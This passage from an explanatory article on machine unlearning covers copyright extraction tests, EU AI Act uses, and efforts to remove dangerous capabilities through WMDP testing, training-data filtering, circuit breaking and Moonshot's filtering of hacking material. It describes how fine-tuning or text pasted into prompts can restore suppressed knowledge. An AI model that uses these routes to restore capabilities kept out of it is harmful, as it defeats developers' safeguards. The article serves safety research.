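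In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), Lemley and Cooper expect US courts to adopt a functional test, under which a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. Both helped write the critique of unlearning, and Lemley has represented AI companies in some of the lawsuits they discuss.

Lemley and Cooper's experiments show how the test would work. They gave Meta's Llama 3.1 70B a short passage from the opening of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and the model generated a near-exact copy of the whole 304-page book. They think a court would probably find that the model contains a copy. The same procedure produced nothing close to the text of Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, which was also in the training data, so they see no legal copy of that book in the model.

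The hard cases lie in between, such as a passage that comes out once in 1,000 attempts. For comparable books that the model had never seen, the probability of producing a passage word for word was at most about $10^{-16}$, so one in 1,000 is far too often to be luck, and the model has memorised the passage in the technical sense. Lemley and Cooper still tend to think that the model holds only the ingredients of a copy if it takes a great many attempts to get the work out. But they note that a continuation with a probability of one in 1,000 may still be the most likely one, and software that searches for the most likely continuation could then find it every time. Whether the model contains a copy might therefore depend on how someone runs it.

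Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, object to treating extraction as proof of what a model contains. Lemley and Cooper describe the argument as comparing extraction to reconstructing a picture from a brain scan, where much of the result comes from the reconstruction. They reply that extraction involves no separate reconstruction system, since the model itself generates the text. The reply is convincing for *Harry Potter*, because a short prompt can't supply 304 pages. Lemley and Cooper also separate memorisation from copyright, since they accept that a model can memorise a passage without containing a copy of it in the legal sense.

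A functional test would make suppression more useful in copyright cases than it is for data deletion. If further training made a book very hard to extract, the developer could argue that the model no longer contained a copy in the legal sense, even if the book still influenced it. A filter leaves the model unchanged, but Lemley and Cooper suggest that courts might treat a copy nobody can practically reach as too trivial to infringe, though courts have not yet extended the law that far.

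Such arguments would be only as reliable as the extraction tests behind them. Lemley and Cooper expect future methods to extract more, and they cite research in which further training on some books led models to reproduce other books. If they are right, a developer that wins a case on today's evidence could lose a later one over the same model.

Fair use might protect a developer even if its model does contain copies. In 2025, federal judges in California held that Anthropic's and Meta's copying of books for training was fair use, though the judge in Meta's case stressed that the plaintiffs had offered little evidence of harm to their market. In 2026, a federal appeals court ruled against a legal research start-up in a dispute over Westlaw content. The court emphasised that this wasn't a generative AI case, but copyright lawyers expect litigants to test its reasoning in AI cases soon, according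 to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

If a company's fair use defense fails, a court could order it to destroy its model. Unlearning seems like a milder remedy, but Lemley and Cooper doubt that anyone can entirely remove a work from an existing model.

### Where an imperfect method may be enough

Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025), in *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, are more hopeful. They examine the EU AI Act rather than the GDPR. The Act, a 2024 law, places its strictest duties on high-risk systems and on general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". They find six possible uses for unlearning: improving accuracy, reducing bias, protecting confidential training data, undoing the effects of maliciously planted data, preventing other harmful outputs, and supporting copyright compliance. They count only methods that change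 a model's parameters, which excludes filters.

Accuracy is their most promising case. The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate enough for their purpose. If mislabelled scans make a medical classifier worse, the developer can unlearn the ones it has found and measure accuracy again. It doesn't have to prove that the scans' influence is gone, or even find every bad label, although some research suggests that removing only part of the bad data can backfire.

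For the other uses, Marino and colleagues report many of the problems that Cooper and colleagues describe. Unlearning can't correct a bias that comes from missing data, and current methods mostly fail on planted data. Confidential data is safer if the developer uses differential privacy from the start, because unlearning some examples can expose others. On copyright, the Act requires developers to have a policy for respecting owners' opt-outs from data mining. Marino and colleagues assume that unlearning a work after training on it doesn't cure the violation, which has already happened. Unlearning might reduce infringing outputs later.

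The two papers differ more in emphasis than in their view of the methods. Unlearning is most promising where a law sets a level of performance that a developer can measure and reach, and least promising where a law gives someone a right over particular data.

### What best efforts would involve

Cooper and colleagues recommend testing each method against one specific legal regime, which a general score for "forgetting" can't do. A copyright test should measure how often a model reproduces protected expression, including near-exact copies, over many attempts. A privacy test should check whether the model reveals personal facts in any wording, because a model that no longer reproduces a biography may still reveal the address in it.

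Barocas and his coauthors also advise judges and regulators to expect reasonable best efforts instead of perfect results. Under that standard, a company that removed the specified data and suppressed related outputs would not face massive fines if its model still produced something similar. They leave judges and policymakers to decide what counts as reasonable.

For the woman who wants her photographs deleted, a demanding version of the standard might require the developer to search the data with more than one tool and tell her how it treated group pictures. The developer would then delete the pictures it found, so that the next model trained from scratch would not use them, and filter outputs in the meantime. Outside testers would try to get past the filter and publish how often they succeeded. The regulator would need to set a date for the retraining, or the temporary filter could become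 permanent. For new models, the regulator could require developers to save a copy of the model before adding data that people are likely to want deleted, so that retraining can start from there. Researchers raised this technique at the 2025 roundtable.

A weaker version would require only that a company do what its competitors do. Since most developers rely on filters, using filters would be enough, and developers would have little reason to develop anything better.

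Under US copyright law, a developer's best efforts would mainly affect the penalty. A company can infringe without intending to, but wilful infringement raises the maximum a court can award from $30,000 to $150,000 per work. Careful suppression could help a developer show that it didn't infringe wilfully, but it wouldn't make an infringing output lawful.

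## Can unlearning take dangerous capabilities out of a model?

In May 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues wrote that unlearning "can help to remove certain undesirable capabilities" from general-purpose AI, such as those that would help someone make weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Their report, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), gave a summit of governments in Seoul an overview of the evidence. Cooper and colleagues quote the claim about unlearning as a notable example of the hope they reject.

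The disagreement is smaller than the quotation suggests. In the same passage, Bengio and colleagues warned that unlearning is often not robust and may damage knowledge the developer wants to keep. They wrote that, ideally, a model would not show the unwanted behaviour even if someone tried to extract it, asked in another language or trained the model a little further.

Later editions are closer to the critics' view. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says current techniques "often suppress rather than fully remove" capabilities, so a model can appear to lack a dangerous ability that someone could reactivate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026) describes unlearning as training that suppresses harmful capabilities. It says such methods can make models substantially safer while losing some beneficial uses, but that developers have struggled to make them withstand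 tampering.

### Why dangerous knowledge is hard to delete

Cooper and colleagues accept that some training data is harmful enough in itself for a developer to find and delete. But much of the danger comes from combining facts that are harmless or have legitimate uses. Their example is a high-school chemistry curriculum, which can be used to derive the formulas of toxic molecules. To prevent that, a developer would have to delete high-school chemistry, and few people would want a general-purpose model without it.

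Yoon and colleagues also ask whether a developer who has to make a model forget how to help with weapons should block only step-by-step instructions or also the chemistry behind them. They regard this as a policy decision that has to come before the choice of method. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) concludes that privacy is the most viable use of unlearning because it involves identifiable records rather than broad capabilities. That is discouraging for safety, since even finding every photograph of one woman is hard.

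The chemistry example shows only that a good enough reasoner could work out a formula from basic principles. A particular model might not manage it, and turning a formula into a finished substance still takes much more work. Deleting the more specialised material could therefore make a weaker model much less useful to an attacker, but this benefit shrinks as models get better at reasoning.

A user can also supply knowledge the model lacks, for example by pasting a technical document into the prompt and asking the model to explain it. Shumailov and colleagues call this "ununlearning".

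Finally, harm depends on what the user knows and intends. Cooper and colleagues imagine a person who has instructions from another source but can't follow them until a model explains the difficult parts. For another person, the model might supply a single missing detail that is harmless by itself. A model that suggests new drugs raises a similar difficulty, because it is meant to let people with less expertise design molecules. It can't establish by itself which of those molecules are safe for people, so drug developers run laboratory experiments and clinical trials.

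If unlearning works, it removes knowledge for every user, so a vaccine researcher loses access to the same information as an attacker. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) contrasts this with safety training, which teaches a model to respond differently depending on how legitimate a request seems.

These arguments establish that no change to a model can guarantee safety, but a change could still be useful. A US executive order from 2023, since rescinded, described the danger as "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts", and Cooper and colleagues deliberately leave open whether the help in their examples would be substantial. A method that stopped most novices but no experts would not guarantee safety, yet a government might reasonably want developers to use it.

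### What WMDP measures

Researchers often test for dangerous knowledge with WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The biology questions, for example, cover knowledge related to biological threats but harmless in itself. Researchers give a model the test before and after unlearning, and treat a drop in accuracy as a sign that the model has lost dangerous knowledge.

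Cooper and colleagues accept that WMDP's multiple-choice questions make measurement easier, but an attacker can ask follow-up questions, paste in documents and combine the answers with other information. WMDP doesn't test whether a model can reason about a forgotten subject once a user has reintroduced it. Yoon and colleagues add that a lower score shows suppression of a capability, not unlearning in their strict sense, because WMDP doesn't correspond to a defined forget set.

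The scores are also a poor guide to how much a model knew before unlearning. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing among four options. A model could therefore score well above chance without knowing any biology, and a lower score after unlearning might only mean that it had become worse at guessing.

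O'Brien and colleagues made two harder versions of the test. For the first, they dropped every question that three other language models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. The second has 1,076 questions. The researchers calculate the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, without showing it the options together, so it can't compare them and pick the odd one out.

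### Leaving the material out before training

If a developer excludes dangerous material before training, the material never influences the model. Retraining from scratch is meant to achieve the same condition, so excluding material beforehand is a favourable test of what removal can do. O'Brien and colleagues tried this with 6.9-billion-parameter language models, which they trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

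They began with 24,453 documents on biology related to biological threats and used another language model to list the key terms. A program then searched the training data for documents with at least two of those terms. The stronger filter discarded all of these documents, which made up 8.4% of the main training data and 9.4% of the data for a shorter final phase. The weaker filter did the same for the main training data, but in the final phase a second program checked each flagged document and kept those it classified as harmless, which cut the share discarded in that phase to about 5%. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

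The filtered models did no better than chance on the version of the test without visible options, and they showed no overall loss of ability outside biology. O'Brien and colleagues compared them with models treated with "circuit breaking", a form of suppression that scrambles a model's internal activity on a dangerous topic. Circuit breaking worked slightly better on the multiple-choice questions, and filtering worked slightly better when the model couldn't see the options.

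The two methods differed much more when the researchers tampered with the models. They trained each model further on the threat-related documents for up to 10,000 steps, using about 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this substantially, whereas other researchers had undone earlier safeguards within several hundred steps, often fewer. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text had no effect on what the filtered models knew about biological threats, because filtering had left much less to restore. The same training quickly undid circuit breaking, which had only suppressed the knowledge. Cooper and colleagues cite a similar finding, that unrelated, harmless training restored abilities a model had supposedly unlearned.

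The resistance is large compared with earlier methods but modest in absolute terms. Each attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They think obtaining good training documents would be harder. Making the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material might require scarcer expertise. That could deter an amateur but probably not a government. O'Brien and colleagues also say nobody knows how the effort spent on such documents relates to the damage the documents could do.

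*Deep Ignorance* also directly supports Cooper and colleagues' point about prompts. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to help write 1,000 new questions from the summaries of biology papers, then asked them with and without the relevant summary in the prompt. The filtered models answered well when they were given the summary. Adding circuit breaking to these models largely prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the text.

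How much this weakness matters depends on who has the text. O'Brien and colleagues argue that if a model can find the information with a search tool, a person could use the same tool without the model, so the model probably adds little. This argument is persuasive when the text is easy to understand, but less so in Cooper and colleagues' example, where a person has the instructions and needs someone to explain them.

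The experiment only partly tests the chemistry objection. A crude list of keywords was enough to keep a body of knowledge out of a model, which suggests that developers don't always need a precise boundary. But O'Brien and colleagues didn't have to decide what counts as dangerous. They took their keywords from documents that the makers of WMDP had already collected, then measured success with questions from the same benchmark. They say they did not try to define which uses of a model are acceptable. They also chose to delete too much rather than too little, and accept that this could affect the models in ways that standard tests miss.

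The models were weak. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the original biology questions, only slightly above the score from always choosing the longest answer. A much stronger model might infer more of the missing knowledge from the remaining data. The experiment also tested only factual knowledge. In other research, filtering out toxic text sometimes made models less robust to certain attacks. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies, such as a willingness to be abusive, which require no special knowledge.

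### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, tried something similar with a practical skill, hacking. In October 2026 it released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model in the 3-trillion-parameter class, more than 400 times the size of O'Brien and colleagues' models. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed cyberattack material from training before it published the model's parameters. The model scored 81% on a hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a version without this precaution and 33% for its predecessor.

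According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Reuters reporting, the test was Moonshot's own and required the model to find and exploit software weaknesses in a controlled environment. Moonshot had removed material from the model's training text and from the exercises in which the model practised tasks and received rewards. The company wanted to reduce the model's hacking ability while keeping its general programming skill.

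The filtering reduced the model's hacking ability, roughly doubling its failure rate from 9.5% to 19%. But this removed only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model, so the model Moonshot released was still much better at hacking than its predecessor.

The most likely explanation is that finding a weakness in software takes much the same understanding of code as writing or repairing it, and Moonshot wanted to keep that understanding. This supports Cooper and colleagues. Programming helps with hacking roughly as high-school chemistry helps with work on toxic molecules, except that programming skill seems to have carried over almost completely. Rare facts about biological threats are easier to separate from other knowledge. But the two projects used different tests, filters and model sizes, so their results don't show that biology is always easier to filter than hacking.

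Neither result shows that a capability is absent. To guarantee that, a developer would have to rule out that any prompt, tool or further training could bring it out. O'Brien and colleagues note that attacks like theirs can only set a lower limit on how badly a model might behave, because someone else may find a better attack. Moonshot's 81% doesn't even suggest that the capability is absent. It also describes the model as released, so it doesn't show how much hacking ability a user could restore by training the model on the missing material.

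According to InternetUA, Moonshot said it aimed to avoid publishing a model that would extend the limit of what AI can do in cyberattacks. This resembles what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls "marginal risk", meaning the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. Reducing a model's cyberattack capabilities can be enough to meet that standard, and Moonshot didn't promise to remove them entirely. But Bengio and colleagues warn in the same report that a series of releases can increase risk substantially even if each adds only a little.

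### Whole systems and "everything but X"

Cooper and colleagues recommend using unlearning alongside other tools, such as acceptable-use policies and licences that restrict what people may do with a model. The experiments with filtering and circuit breaking support this advice, since filtering resisted further training better and circuit breaking made it harder to use dangerous text supplied in a prompt. A company that runs its own model can also filter its inputs and outputs and close the accounts of people who misuse it.

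They also want policymakers to judge whole systems, not only models. Open-weight models come without the developer's filters, so anyone who builds a product on one has to add their own, and an attacker can leave them out. The developer also can't recall the parameters after publishing them. Suppression is therefore more useful in a closed model, whose users can't alter the parameters. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites Cooper and colleagues among those who doubt the stronger claims for unlearning, but still describes some suppression as potentially helpful for closed models.

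One advantage of filtering the training data for open-weight models is that the effect carries over to every copy. OpenAI used some tamper-resistance techniques for its gpt-oss models and reported that versions deliberately retrained for harm did not reach its threshold for high capability. Even so, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats the real-world effectiveness of such measures as uncertain.

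Xu and colleagues point out that an AI agent's search index, memory or outside tools could also bring back information that a developer has kept out of the model. Testing the model alone therefore can't show that the whole system lacks that information.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could leave dangerous knowledge out of a closed model and put it in a separate database that only trusted users could connect to. A vaccine researcher could then get help that a stranger could not. The company would still have to decide whom to trust, but it could treat users differently, which unlearning alone doesn't allow.

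Cooper and colleagues' last recommendation is to give up on a model that can do "everything but X". They compare this hope to what the computer scientist Ed Felten calls the "Fallacy of the Almost-General-Purpose Computer". A toaster can't be used to design a weapon, but it also lacks what makes a personal computer useful, the ability to run almost any program. There is no simple, reliable way to keep that flexibility while preventing every harmful use.

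The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* are a partial counterexample, since they did about as well as unfiltered models outside biology but no better than chance on one test of the filtered subject. They became more like Felten's computer when someone put the missing text in the prompt. But a computer can't run a program it doesn't have, and dangerous knowledge can be hard to get. Filtering is most useful when an attacker would struggle to find the missing information and the model can't infer it from the rest of its training data.
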